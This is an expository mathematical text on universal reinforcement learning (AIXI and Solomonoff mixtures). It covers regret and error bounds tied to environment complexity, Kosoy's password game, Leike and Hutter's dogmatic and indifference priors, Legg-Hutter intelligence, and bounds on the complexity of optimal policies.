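plus a constant that does not depend on ν. At each step, the squared error is at most the expected logarithm of the ratio between ν's probability for the next symbol and ξ's. Added up over all steps, these logarithms are the total shortfall of ξ's predictions, which dominance limits, as before, to ln(1/w(ν)), or K(ν) ln 2. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* extends the proof to environments that take actions as input.

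Both bounds contain 1/w(ν), but the prediction bound contains only its logarithm.

For a computable binary sequence, a simpler argument bounds the number of errors. Suppose the predictor always chooses the bit with the higher probability under ξ. Whenever it is wrong, the true bit had a probability of at most ½ under ξ, so ξ's probability for the true sequence so far falls by at least half. That probability never falls below 2^(−K(ν)), so the predictor makes at most K(ν) errors.

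Having to make decisions does not raise the price by itself. Hutter gives a bound for a predictor that chooses an action at each step and suffers a loss between 0 and 1, depending on the action and the next symbol. If a predictor that knows ν has a total expected loss of L, the one that uses ξ loses at most

2K(ν) ln 2 + 2√(L K(ν) ln 2)

more. For K(ν) = 20 and L = 1000 this is about 263, and a 21st bit adds about 7. The actions in this setting have no effect on the sequence, and the predictor sees the next symbol whatever it did. It learns as much from a bad action as from a good one.

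The table compares the two prices. The prediction column leaves out the additive constant.

| K(ν) | Total squared prediction error, at most | Factor 2^K(ν) in the Bayes-regret bound | ε + Δ needed to guarantee a regret of 0.1 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 1,024 | 10^(−4) |
| 20 | 13.9 | about 1 million | 10^(−7) |
| 100 | 69.3 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 8 × 10^(−32) |

The factor 2^K(ν) comes from an upper bound that is loose for some environments, but in others no agent can avoid an exponential factor.

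### Guessing a password

Hutter describes a class of environments much like the lock with a secret code. If any one of N actions could be the right one, every policy makes at least N − 1 errors in one of the N environments, where N is about 2^K(ν). Hutter concludes that no useful error bound can depend on K(ν) alone, because the number of steps that matters in practice is far below 2^K(ν).

Vanessa Kosoy's password game has only two actions, 0 and 1, so its difficulty can't be due to a large action set. The agent types a password of n + 1 bits into a terminal, one bit per step. If the whole entry is correct, the terminal unlocks, and the agent receives reward 1 at every step until it chooses to restart the game. If the entry is wrong, the terminal clears and the agent can try again. The reward is 0 whenever the terminal is locked.

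A description of this environment consists of its short rules and the password, so K(ν) is about n for most passwords. The game has no traps and a small diameter, which is the longest time that an agent who knows the environment needs to get from one state to another. Kosoy gives the diameter as n + 1, the time needed to unlock an empty terminal. An agent that starts from a wrong first bit needs up to 2n + 1 steps, but this does not affect the argument.

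An agent that does not know the password can only try passwords one after another. There are 2^(n+1) passwords, so it needs about 2ⁿ attempts on average. For a 20-bit password, this is about 524,000 attempts, or more than 10 million steps. Each additional bit doubles the number of attempts.

It would be natural to hope for something better. K(ν) measures how much information the agent has to learn, and Kosoy notes that Russo and Van Roy found that regret in bandit problems grows with the square root of the prior's entropy, another measure of missing information. The corresponding hope is that the total regret over T steps is at most of the order of

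K^α τ^β T^δ

where τ is the diameter and α, β and δ are constants, with δ below 1 so that the regret per step goes to zero.

The password game rules this out. In the first T = 2ⁿ steps, the agent can complete at most 2ⁿ/(n + 1) entries. If the password is random, the chance that one of them is correct is at most 1/(2(n + 1)). An agent that knew the password would receive a reward at nearly every step, so the expected regret is close to 2ⁿ. But the hoped-for bound is a polynomial in n times 2^(δn), which is smaller than 2ⁿ once n is large enough. For example, with n = 30, α = β = 1 and δ = ½, the bound is about 60 million before constant factors, while the regret is more than a billion.

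A simplicity-weighted prior still helps if the password is simple. Suppose the agent knows the rules and gives each password p the weight 2^(−K(p)). Its best plan is to try the passwords with the highest weight first. Since the weights sum to at most 1, at most 2^k passwords have complexity k or less. The agent therefore finds a password of complexity k within 2^k attempts, however long the password is. If a string of 1000 zeros has a complexity of 15 bits, the agent needs at most 32,768 attempts, compared with about 2⁹⁹⁹ on average if it tried passwords in random order. This is an elementary argument, not a published theorem.

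For some tasks, perhaps nobody knows whether the number of errors grows linearly or exponentially with K(ν), the complexity of the true environment. Hutter considers AIXI as a predictor of a computable binary sequence, with reward 1 for each correct bit and a horizon of one step. The proven bound on its errors is a multiple of 2^K(ν), because each error is only sure to eliminate one program, whereas each error by Solomonoff's predictor eliminates half the weight. AIXI does not know in advance that it is predicting a sequence, so when it gets no reward for choosing 1, it cannot infer that 0 was right. Hutter suspects that the true number of errors is proportional to K(ν), because he found no sequence on which AIXI does worse, but he has not proved it.

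### Bounds that count environments

At most 2^k environments have complexity k or less, so a cost proportional to the number of environments is exponential in k. In general, agents cannot avoid such a cost.

In *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) study an agent that knows only that its environment is one of N arbitrary environments. They count an error at each step where the value of the agent's policy from then on is more than ε below the best possible.

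Their algorithm keeps a list of plausible environments and finds the policy whose predicted value differs most between two of them. If the difference is large, the agent follows that policy for a while and compares its reward with the two predictions. At least one prediction must be wrong, and the algorithm drops an environment once the total error of its predictions is too large. If no large difference remains, the agent follows the optimal policy for the first environment on the list. That policy must then also be nearly optimal in the true environment.

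With high probability, the number of errors is at most of the order of

N / (ε²(1 − γ))

up to logarithmic factors, with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Lattimore and colleagues also give a class for which no algorithm can do better, apart from those factors. It has N actions, and a different one is slightly better than the rest in each environment. Trying one action provides no information about which of the others is best.

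An infinite class of environments can also have a finite bound if finitely many small balls cover it. Two environments are close if every policy has nearly the same value in both after every history. N is then the number of balls. Finitely many such balls can't cover the class of all computable environments, and Lattimore and colleagues report that no agent has a finite error bound that holds for the whole class.

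For deterministic environments, Sunehag and Hutter prove a linear bound with a short argument. Their optimistic agent picks the environment and policy that together promise the highest value, and follows that policy until an observation contradicts the environment. If no contradiction comes within the next ℓ steps, the agent receives the promised rewards over that time. The promise was at least as high as the best value in the true environment, which was also on the list. With ℓ large enough that later rewards add at most ε to the value, errors can therefore occur only in the ℓ steps before a contradiction. Each contradiction removes at least one false environment, so the number of errors is at most

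(N − 1) ln(1/ε) / (1 − γ)

again with values between 0 and 1. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, each contradiction accounts for at most 461 errors. A class of 1,024 environments then permits about 471,000 errors, and a class of 2²⁰ permits about 483 million. In the password game, a failed entry rules out exactly one password, which is the worst case for this argument.

Like other guarantees about later errors, these bounds do not count what the agent loses by entering a trap.

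### How structure lowers the price

In many classes, a single observation rules out a large share of the environments. Sunehag and Hutter use this to replace the number of environments in their bound with a number that can be exponentially smaller.

They describe each observation as a list of features, one of which is the reward. A law is a rule that predicts some of the features from the history and the latest action. A set of laws defines an environment if the laws together always predict every feature and never contradict each other. If an observation contradicts a law, the agent can discard that law and every environment that relies on it.

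The earlier proof then works with laws in place of environments. The number of contradictions is at most the total number of laws minus the smallest number of them that can define an environment. The theorem covers deterministic laws.

In their example, the observation is a list of m binary features that never change. There are 2^m such environments, but 2m laws generate them all, one for each value of each feature. Each environment needs m of these laws, so at most m contradictions can occur. For m = 20, this lowers the error bound from 483 million to about 9,200. One more feature doubles the number of environments but raises the maximum number of contradictions by only one, so each bit again adds to the error bound instead of multiplying it.

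This example shows only how to count, because the agent sees the whole list in its first observation and needs neither bound. The password game shows a real saving if we add a lamp that lights up after each correct bit. The agent can then type all zeros, note where the lamp lights up, and enter the correct password on its second attempt. The number of environments is still 2^(n+1) and the complexity is still about n, but the number of attempts falls from about 2ⁿ to two. How hard an environment is to learn therefore depends not only on K(ν) but also on whether the agent can test the unknown bits separately.

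In a factored Markov decision process, the state is made up of several variables, each of which depends on only a few of the others. Twenty on/off variables have more than a million joint states, but if the next value of each depends only on the action and three of the variables, 160 probabilities per action describe the whole system. Osband and Van Roy (2014) prove in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs* that regret can grow polynomially with the number of such parameters, which may be exponentially smaller than the number of states. The agent must know in advance that the environment factors in this way. Without that knowledge, the time needed to guarantee a near-optimal policy grows at least in proportion to the number of states times the number of actions.

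Learning theorists also have a more general measure of a class's difficulty, the decision-estimation coefficient of Foster and colleagues, which weighs the regret an agent risks against the information it gains. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), from Kosoy's group, extends this theory, and its announcement describes Foster and colleagues' original regret bounds as close to tight for all "reasonable" classes.

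Observation can also reduce the penalty for complexity before the agent has to guess anything. Hutter points out that a bound of 2^K(ν) becomes small once the history contains most of the information about ν, because then only the remaining complexity of ν given the history counts. If the terminal displayed its password on the screen, the weight of the true environment would rise from about 2^(−n) to a constant after the first observation. This argument assumes that the environment reveals the information early enough, in whatever form.

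### Separating structure from chance

Kosoy proposes changing what a regret bound requires of the agent. A random password has no pattern to learn, so no method beats trying every possibility. It may be unfair to compare the agent with one that knew the password from the start. Kosoy suggests treating the password as a chance outcome, like a coin toss, and requiring the agent to learn only the rules of the game.

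This needs a principled way to separate chance from uncertainty about which environment is the true one. If we counted all uncertainty as chance, the whole mixture ξ would be a single hypothesis, and the Bayes-optimal policy would have no regret by definition.

Kosoy draws the line with a notion called sophistication, from the theory of algorithmic statistics. One can describe a string x as the output of a program p, which halts on every input, when it runs on some input y. Consider only descriptions that are nearly as short as possible, with

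length of p + length of y ≤ K(x) + c

for a small allowance c. The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest p among these descriptions. It measures the structured part of x, and y holds the random part. A typical string of coin flips has a sophistication near zero, because p can simply copy its input. For a typical password game, p contains the rules and y the password.

Let P be the sophistication of the environment. Kosoy hopes for a regret bound of the order of

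P^α 2^(η(K + c − P)) τ^β T^δ

where η is another constant. Each structured bit would then have only a polynomial price, and the exponential price would apply to the K + c − P bits of random information. The password game is no longer a counterexample, because nearly all of its bits are random and the bound permits an exponential regret.

Kosoy proposes this bound without proving it, though she has proved that the simpler polynomial bound fails, and she leaves open how best to choose c. Even if the bound holds, it will sometimes be far too loose. In the game with the lamp, it still allows exponential regret because the password is just as random as before, although the agent needs only two attempts.

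### What the weights can guarantee

No prior can make the Bayes-regret bound guarantee low regret in many environments at once. The bound guarantees regret of at most r in ν only if w(ν) ≥ (ε + Δ)/r. Since the weights sum to at most 1, at most r/(ε + Δ) environments can have that much weight. If ε + Δ is 0.001 and r is 0.1, the limit is 100 environments, and a prior that gives equal weight to more than 100 environments provides the guarantee for none of them.

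The weights 2^(−K) give this guarantee to environments of at most 6 bits, measured on the chosen reference machine. At 7 bits, the bound permits a regret of 0.128, and from 10 bits on it permits any regret. A simplicity-weighted prior thus gives strong guarantees for a few very simple environments and almost none for complex ones. In a complex environment, the agent has to rely on structure it can learn piece by piece, or on observations that reveal most of what it needs to know.

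## How badly can a universal prior mislead the agent that plans with it?

A universal prior is enough for good prediction, but Leike and Hutter show that it guarantees almost nothing about how well an agent that plans with it will do. For any computable policy, however bad, they construct a universal prior under which AIXI follows that policy as long as it expects a little reward from doing so.

### A prior that makes every policy optimal

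Their simpler construction is for an agent with a finite lifetime m, which ignores all rewards after step m. It uses the mixture that results from feeding a universal machine U random bits as its program and the agent's actions as input. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter build a new machine U′ that reads the first m bits of its program as a key s and runs the remaining program p on U. At each step t up to m, U′ flips the agent's action before passing it to U if bit t of the key is 1:

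U′(sp, a₁…aₘ) = U(p, a₁…aₘ xor s)

Since the key is random, U receives a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The first m percepts therefore have the same distribution under every policy. Under the new mixture, called the indifference prior, every policy has the same value and is therefore optimal, so AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

The agent can't learn the key in time to use it, because each bit affects only one action and the agent gets no evidence about the bit until it has taken that action.

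U′ is still universal because a key of m zeros changes nothing, so any program for U runs on U′ with m extra bits. In the heaven and hell example, flipping the first action turns each environment into the other. If U gives them weights in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, U′ gives them equal weights, and the agent no longer has any reason to prefer either action.

Leike and Hutter call this choice of machine unnatural because its shortest program has more than m bits and each lifetime requires a different machine. They point out a similar problem in prediction, where the bound of K(x) errors on a sequence x allows an error at each of the first m steps if K(x) is larger than m.

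### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior does not need a finite lifetime, and its effect can last forever. Choose a computable policy π that does not randomise, a universal mixture ξ and a small number ε > 0. Let χ be the environment with these two rules:

- While the agent has taken only the actions that π prescribes, χ gives every percept the same probability as ξ does.
- From the agent's first departure from π, χ gives reward 0 at every step forever.

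A program can run π to check each action, so χ belongs to the class of lower semicomputable environments. This is why π must be computable. The dogmatic prior is the mixture

ξ′ = ½χ + (ε/2)ξ

It is universal, because an environment with weight w(ν) in ξ has a weight of at least (ε/2)w(ν) in ξ′.

Suppose the agent has obeyed π so far and h is the resulting history. Since χ and ξ gave the percepts in h the same probability, the posterior weight of χ is

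½χ(h) / [½χ(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)] = 1/(1 + ε)

This is also its share of the total weight at the start, and it doesn't change while the agent obeys. The other component, ξ, keeps the remaining ε/(1 + ε).

The agent now compares two options.

1. If it continues to obey π, it expects V(π, ξ | h), because χ and ξ agree about everything that happens under π.
2. If it takes any other action, it gets nothing in χ and at most 1 in ξ. The value of this option is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

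Whenever V(π, ξ | h) is above ε, the only optimal action is therefore the one π prescribes. With ε = 0.01, χ has about 99% of the weight, and deviating from π is worth at most 0.0099. The agent keeps following π even if it expects only slightly more than 1% of the maximum reward.

### A bandit with two arms

Let the true environment ν be a bandit whose left arm always pays 0.3 and whose right arm always pays 0.9. Let π be the policy that always pulls the left arm. As the agent follows π, ξ's estimate of π's value approaches 0.3. The table shows the agent's options once the estimate is close to 0.3, with ε = 0.01.

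| Option | Value in χ | Value in ξ | Value in the dogmatic prior ξ′ | Value in the true environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pulling the left arm | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Switch to the right arm | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.0099 | 0.9 |

If ξ's estimate for the left arm never falls to 0.01, the agent pulls that arm forever and has a regret of 0.6. A much weaker bias can have the same effect. If ξ already predicted both arms correctly, χ would need just over two thirds of the weight, because a one-third chance of 0.9 has an expected value of 0.3.

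In terms of the rating condition, the error is entirely underrating, because the agent is right about the arm it pulls but its prior undervalues the other arm by at least 0.89.

The Bayes-regret bound gives no protection here, even though Δ is small. The policy π has no regret in χ, where no departure from it earns anything, and the rest of the prior has a total weight of at most ε/2. The Bayes regret of π under ξ′, and therefore Δ, is at most ε/2, which is only 0.005 when ε = 0.01. But the true environment may have a weight of only (ε/2)w(ν), and dividing ε/2 by this weight gives a bound of 1/w(ν), which is never below 1. This elementary argument, which is not a published theorem, shows that a prior can have a small Δ just because it puts nearly all its weight on an environment that favours one policy.

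Leike and Hutter note that the same method can keep AIXI in any loop of a Markov decision process that gives nonzero expected reward. It also works for sequence prediction with a reward of 1 for each correct bit. If π predicts only every third bit correctly, its average reward is 1/3, and an AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior does worse than random guessing.

Leike later revised the proof to also cover classes that do not contain their own mixture. In this version, every environment has a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows π and gives zero reward after any departure from π. The twin receives a share 1 − ε of the original's weight. The agent may learn much about the world by following π, but each percept supports an environment and its twin equally, so the agent never learns whether departures are safe.

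*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, includes a small example in which an agent starts in the corner of a grid and believes that the neighbouring squares are very probably traps. It would lose 5 points per step forever if it fell into a trap, but loses 1 point per step by waiting. The grid contains no traps, yet the agent stays in its corner for the whole run and never earns a positive reward. The programmers chose this prior to produce the failure, so the run shows how such a failure can happen but not how often it would happen by accident.

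### Would experience refute the belief in hell?

Some readers objected to the result online, saying that an agent would soon learn that it was not in hell. This is true of cruder priors. Suppose a prior puts 99% of its weight on an environment where the left arm always gives a reward of exactly 0.3 and the right arm leads to zero reward forever. If the left arm really gives 0.4, pulling it once refutes this hypothesis, and the agent continues with the remaining 1% of its prior.

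The reply was that a better-designed hell, such as χ, makes the same predictions as an ordinary universal prior for as long as the agent obeys. If the left arm gives a reward of 0.4, the relative weights of χ and ξ do not change, because both gave that reward the same probability. A single reward after a disobedient action would refute χ. But the agent considers it 99% likely that disobeying would end all future reward, so it never disobeys.

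Someone outside could try to free the agent by giving it no reward for obeying. The reward it expects would then fall, and once that was low enough, the agent would have little to lose by trying something else. But if ε is one in a billion, even a rare accidental reward could keep the expected reward above ε.

Another objection was that the agent's behaviour is sensible, since someone who is 99% sure that the right arm leads to hell should avoid it. This is correct and consistent with the theorem, because the agent plans perfectly for its prior. But the 99% comes from the choice of reference machine, not from evidence. A preference for simple environments doesn't settle what the probability should be, because each machine has its own measure of simplicity.

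Readers also compared the problem to Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous gain or loss dominates an agent's decisions. An agent could avoid some such cases by ignoring very small probabilities, but this would not help against the dogmatic prior, where the stakes lie between 0 and 1 and the agent considers hell very likely.

### AIXI as an imitator

So far π's expected value has had to be above ε. Leike and Hutter use discounting to remove this restriction, proving that for every computable policy π and every ε > 0, there is a universal prior whose optimal policies have a value within ε of π's value in every environment, including uncomputable ones.

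For γ = 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, the proof works as follows.

1. Rewards after the first 459 steps add at most 0.01 to the value, so it is enough for AIXI to imitate π until then.
2. There are only finitely many histories of up to 459 steps, because the numbers of actions and percepts are finite.
3. After each of these histories, ξ gives π a positive expected value, because some environment in the class fits the history and gives rewards from then on.
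4. The smallest of these finitely many values is positive. A dogmatic prior whose own ε is below it makes AIXI obey π for all 459 steps, whatever happens.

An agent with a finite lifetime can imitate π exactly. The policy π may also be excellent, in which case the dogmatic prior makes AIXI excellent too. Universality allows both good and bad outcomes, so it gives no evidence about which to expect.

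### Legg-Hutter intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence in 2007, based on the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent's score is its value averaged over all computable environments with universal weights:

Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) V(π, ν)

By linearity, this score equals V(π, ξ), so AIXI has the highest possible score by definition if both use the same prior. Genewein and colleagues still present the score as a formal definition of machine intelligence, and they say the big difficulty is that it is uncomputable. Leike and Hutter's results reveal another difficulty, which would remain even with unlimited computing power.

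| What is fixed | What one may choose | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The measure's prior | AIXI's prior | AIXI scores within ε of the lowest possible score |
| AIXI's prior | The measure's prior | AIXI scores at most ε, and other policies score at least 1 − ε |
| Any computable policy | The measure's prior | The policy scores within ε of the highest possible score |

To prove the first result, Leike and Hutter begin with a policy that minimises expected reward. No program computes this policy, but a finite table of its first actions gives a computable policy with almost the same score. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI then imitates the computable policy.

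The second result follows from the heaven and hell example alone. The measure gives weight 1 − ε to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven. If ε is 0.001, every deterministic policy scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action.

For the third result, the measure uses the dogmatic prior for the chosen policy. An AIXI with that prior has the highest score, and the chosen policy scores within ε of it. If the chosen policy is to do nothing, then doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy under that universal prior.

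### Pareto optimality

Pareto optimality is a criterion that does not depend on the prior's weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that every policy that is optimal for a mixture with positive weights is Pareto optimal. If another policy did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, it would have a higher weighted average, which is impossible because the optimal policy already maximizes that average.

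AIXI is therefore Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that in the class of all computable environments, every other policy is too. If two policies π and σ perform differently in some environment, they must take different actions after some history that both can reach. Another environment produces this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action, but 0 forever if it takes another. π does better than σ in this environment, so σ does not Pareto dominate π. The environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs to contain only one history and one action.

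Hutter also proposed a stricter criterion, balanced Pareto optimality, which does use the weights. It requires that, for every alternative σ,

Σ w(ν) [V(π, ν) − V(σ, ν)] ≥ 0

An alternative policy may do better in some environments, but its weighted gains can't exceed its weighted losses. With the weights 2^(−K), a loss of 0.0005 in an environment of complexity 10 can offset a gain of about 0.5 in one of complexity 20. By linearity, the criterion requires π to be optimal in ξ, which is the same as having the highest Legg-Hutter score. The criterion therefore depends on the reference machine in the same way as the score.

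Leike and Hutter conclude that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or depends on the choice of universal machine. They call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence.

### Why no invariance theorem protects action

The invariance theorem for program lengths has a counterpart for probabilities. If U and V are two universal machines, the probabilities M that they give to any string x differ by at most constant factors, as *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains:

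c · M_U(x) ≤ M_V(x) ≤ C · M_U(x)

For this reason, researchers in algorithmic information theory have usually treated the choice of machine as largely insignificant.

The same inequalities hold for the universal mixtures that agents use. Since rewards are never negative, a policy's values in the two mixtures also differ by at most these factors. But an agent chooses by comparing policies, and differences of this size can reverse which policy has the higher value. The order is certain to stay the same only if one policy's value is more than C/c times the other's. If C/c is 2¹⁰⁰, the worse policy's value must be below 10^(−30). This is another elementary argument rather than a published theorem.

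In the heaven and hell example, one agent might give ν₁ a weight of 0.9 and ν₂ a weight of 0.1, while another does the reverse. Their priors differ by a factor of at most 9. When the agents only predict in ν₂, the bounds on their total squared errors over an infinite sequence differ by only ln 9, about 2.2. When they act in ν₂, one has no regret and the other has a regret of 1, the largest possible.

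More data does not close this gap. Neth (2022) notes in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that one response to the arbitrary choice of machine is that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. But the dogmatic prior ξ′ and the original mixture ξ make identical predictions from the start about the data an obedient agent receives. They disagree only about what would follow other actions, and the agent gets no data on those.

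A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so it doesn't have this problem. Leike and Hutter attribute the agent's problem to discounting, which requires the agent to start exploiting what it knows as soon as possible, while it still relies heavily on its prior. They mention extra exploration and optimism as ways to reduce the problem.

### Where the construction fails

The effect of the dogmatic prior depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Leike and Hutter observe that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if its horizon is always one step, because it is then "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". With a long horizon, obeying the policy that predicts only every third bit correctly always seems to be worth about 1/3, because the agent counts the later bits that it will get right. With a one-step horizon, only the current bit matters. Once the agent has learned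 to expect almost no reward for a wrong prediction, it tries the other bit and receives reward 1, which refutes χ.

A short horizon does not help in every task. In the bandit, the left arm gives a reward of 0.3 on every pull, and by the definition of χ, the reward is already zero at the first disobedient step. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore still prefers the left arm.

The construction also fails for the class of ergodic Markov decision processes if the agent's horizon grows without limit. By Hutter's self-optimizing theorem, the agent then comes to act optimally, whatever positive weights its prior gives the environments in the class. Leike explains that an agent can explore such an environment to any required degree of confidence in a fixed number of steps. These steps take up a vanishing fraction of the horizon as it grows.

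Ergodicity and a growing horizon both matter. An ergodic environment contains no permanent hell, but a long temporary one can affect an agent with a fixed horizon almost as much. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, rewards that begin after 1000 steps of punishment add at most about 0.00004 to the value, but with γ = 0.99999 they can add 0.99. Leike notes that if the horizon stays bounded, a dogmatic prior can lock the agent into a bad policy even in ergodic environments.

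The theorems prove that bad universal priors exist, but not that they are common. Leike and Hutter regard the machines behind both constructions as unnatural and hope their results will guide the search for a natural one. However, the dogmatic prior takes few extra bits to describe when π and ε are simple. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) suggests that if some classes of universal machines are especially suitable for induction, they must not permit arbitrary weights.

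## Does a simple prior have a simple optimal policy, and why would one want that?

A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy, but a long and arbitrary policy requires a prior with a long description. This is because a prior with a short description has an optimal policy with a short description, under conditions that the usual one-line argument omits.

### From the prior to the policy

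The bound is

K(π*ξ) ≤ K(ξ) + c

Here π*ξ is the optimal policy for ξ that a fixed tie-breaking rule selects, and the constant c is the same for every ξ. Kosoy gave the argument in reply to Abram Demski, who had asked whether Ockham's razor has a counterpart for choosing policies. She pointed out that "find the optimal policy" is a short instruction, so adding it to a description of an environment gives a description of the optimal policy that is only slightly longer. Kosoy was discussing single hypotheses, but the argument also applies to the mixture ξ, because ξ is itself an environment.

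The argument is easiest to check for an agent that lives for m steps, when some program computes ξ's probabilities as exact fractions. A planning program can then work backwards:

1. For every history of m − 1 steps, it uses ξ to compute the expected reward of each action. It records the best action, or the alphabetically first one if several tie.
2. For every history of m − 2 steps, it does the same, but adds the value it has already computed for what follows.
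3. It continues in this way until it reaches the first step.

The planner is the same program for every ξ. Together with a program for ξ and the number m, it determines the whole policy, so

K(π*ξ) ≤ K(ξ) + K(m) + c

The extra term is small because K(m) grows only roughly as fast as log m. If the agent discounts its rewards, the description must also include γ. From here on, γ is fixed and c includes the length of its description.

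A lookup table could instead list the right action for each situation. With two possible percepts, an agent with a lifetime of m steps can face 2^m − 1 different sequences of percepts. With two possible actions, the table needs one bit for each sequence. It therefore takes 1,023 bits for 10 steps, about a million for 20 and about 10¹³⁸ for 459, while the planner's description hardly grows over this range.

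The planner still has to examine all those sequences, so its running time grows exponentially even though its length does not. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Kosoy notes that finding the best policy may be intractable even when simulating the environment is easy. If an agent uses a shortcut method g instead of exact planning, its policy takes at most K(ξ) + K(g) + c bits, so the policy is still short if g has a short description.

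### Infinite lifetimes and near-ties

*Jelly Bean World* (2020), a paper about a testbed for agents that never stop learning, contains a short proof for an agent with an infinite lifetime. The paper argues that, for large enough T, a planner that looks T steps ahead chooses the same action as the optimal policy.

The proof does not include a way for the planner to determine that T is large enough. With discounting, the planner can do this if one action is strictly best. Rewards more than T steps away can change a value by at most γ^T, so the planner can increase T until the leading action is ahead by more than that. If two actions are exactly tied for best, the lead never gets that large and the planner never stops. Accepting any nearly optimal policy avoids this problem.

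Leike proves a matching result about computability. If ξ and the discounting are computable and ξ's probabilities sum to 1, then some program computes an ε-optimal policy. For an exactly optimal policy, Leike guarantees only a program that may revise its answer finitely many times, without indicating which answer is final.

The universal mixture does not meet these conditions, since programs can only approximate its probabilities from below. A short hint is enough to rescue the bound if the policy only has to be near-optimal from the first step. Let v be the largest multiple of 2^(−n) that is strictly less than V*(ξ). A program that is given v can search for a good policy as follows:

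1. It goes through all finite tables of actions, with some default action after the table ends.
2. For each table, it computes better and better lower bounds on the table's value in ξ, switching between tables so that it never gets stuck on one.
3. It stops when some table's lower bound exceeds v, and follows that table.

The search must end, because discounting makes late rewards negligible, so some finite table has a value as close to V*(ξ) as we like. The policy it finds is within 2^(−n) of optimal. Writing down v takes n bits once n is known, which gives

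K(π) ≤ K(ξ) + n + K(n) + c

An accuracy of 1% requires n = 7. The bound shows that a short near-optimal policy exists but doesn't provide a way to find it, because there is no general method for finding v. The argument is elementary and is not a published theorem. It is compatible with the uncomputability of AIXI because the policy may do badly after histories that are unlikely under ξ.

### Why the mixture can be simpler than its members

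These bounds can be useful because K(ξ) is sometimes small. In the earlier mixture of locks with 1000-bit codes, K(ξ) is far smaller than the complexity of nearly every lock.

We can describe a mixture over a large class by giving only the class and a rule for the weights, but to describe one member we have to give the class and then say which member we mean.

We can describe the universal mixture without even listing its environments. If we define it by running random programs on a universal machine, we need to describe little more than the machine. To describe a typical environment in the mixture, we also need a long program for the machine to run.

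The description of the mixture ξ can be short because it leaves out which member ν is the true environment, and the agent has to learn this from its percepts. Singling out ν takes about log₂(1/w(ν)) bits, or K(ν) bits with the universal weights. This number is also an upper bound on the total shortfall of ξ's predictions when ν is the true environment.

### What a short prior rules out

Read backwards, the bound for a computable prior and a finite lifetime is

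K(ξ) ≥ K(π*ξ) − K(m) − c

If the selected policy needs a million bits to describe, the prior needs about a million bits too. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (2013) contains the related result that simple environments cannot have complex optimal action sequences. Given the environment, describing the first t optimal actions takes only about K(t) more bits.

The inequality applies only to a uniquely optimal policy or to the one that the tie-breaking rule selects. If there are ties, a simple prior may also have complex optimal policies. The mixture of locks was an example, and the indifference prior is the extreme case because every policy is optimal under it. In such cases the complexity of the agent's behaviour comes from how it breaks ties, and a designer could hide instructions in the tie-breaking rule. A limit on K(ξ) is therefore useful only if that rule is also simple.

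The argument with the hint gives a similar limit for the universal mixture. If all policies within 2^(−n) of optimal behave alike in some respect, a program of at most K(ξ) + n + K(n) + c bits produces that behaviour. Suppose a designer wants a patient agent to begin with a list of 1000 randomly chosen actions, and to lose more than 1/1024 in value under the prior for any departure from the list. The list almost certainly has no short description, so K(ξ) must be at least about 990 − K(10) − c bits.

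A counting argument reaches a similar conclusion without any assumption about computability:

1. At most 2^k priors have complexity k or less.
2. With fixed discounting and a fixed tie-breaking rule, each prior selects exactly one policy.
3. All the priors of up to k bits together therefore select at most 2^k policies.

An agent with two actions and two percepts has 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies for the first 10 steps alone. Priors of up to 100 bits can select at most 2¹⁰⁰ of them, a fraction of 2^(−923), or about 10^(−278). A designer limited to such priors therefore has at most 100 bits of choice about the agent's behaviour.

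The counting argument applies even to AIXI, even though no program can compute its policy. But the argument doesn't show which policies remain possible, and some of them could be very bad.

### The price of dogma and indifference

Leike and Hutter take an ordinary reference machine U and one of their bad universal machines, U′, and bound the length in bits of the interpreter needed to run each on the other.

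| Prior | Extra bits to run U′ on U, at most | Extra bits to run U on U′, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior for a lifetime m | K(U) + K(m) + O(1) | m |
| Dogmatic prior for a policy π | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + O(1) | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

The middle column limits the complexity of the bad prior, since an interpreter for U′ is most of what we need to describe the mixture U′ generates. K(U) is the length of the shortest program with which U simulates itself, and O(1) is a constant.

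For the dogmatic prior, the important term is K(π). Putting a policy into the prior takes roughly as many bits as writing the policy down, so the construction takes about a million bits to enforce a policy of a million arbitrary instructions. A better construction could save little, because the inequality in the previous section requires about that many bits whenever the prior penalizes departures from the policy heavily enough.

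The last column shows how much the dogmatic machine penalises ordinary hypotheses. If ε is 0.01, an environment with a 50-bit program on U has a program of at most 57 bits on the dogmatic machine. If ε is one in a billion, the limit is 80 bits.

The two columns restrict different things. A designer can make a dogma extremely strong by choosing a tiny ε, and this adds few bits in the middle column if ε is easy to describe. For example, 2^(−1,000,000) takes hardly more bits to describe than the number 1,000,000, but it adds a million bits in the last column. Similarly, for the indifference prior, a lifetime of a million steps is easy to describe, but programs for U need a million extra bits on the new machine.

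Requiring a short interpreter in both directions would therefore exclude long dogmas, extremely strong dogmas and indifference over long lifetimes, but not a moderately strong dogma in favour of a short policy.

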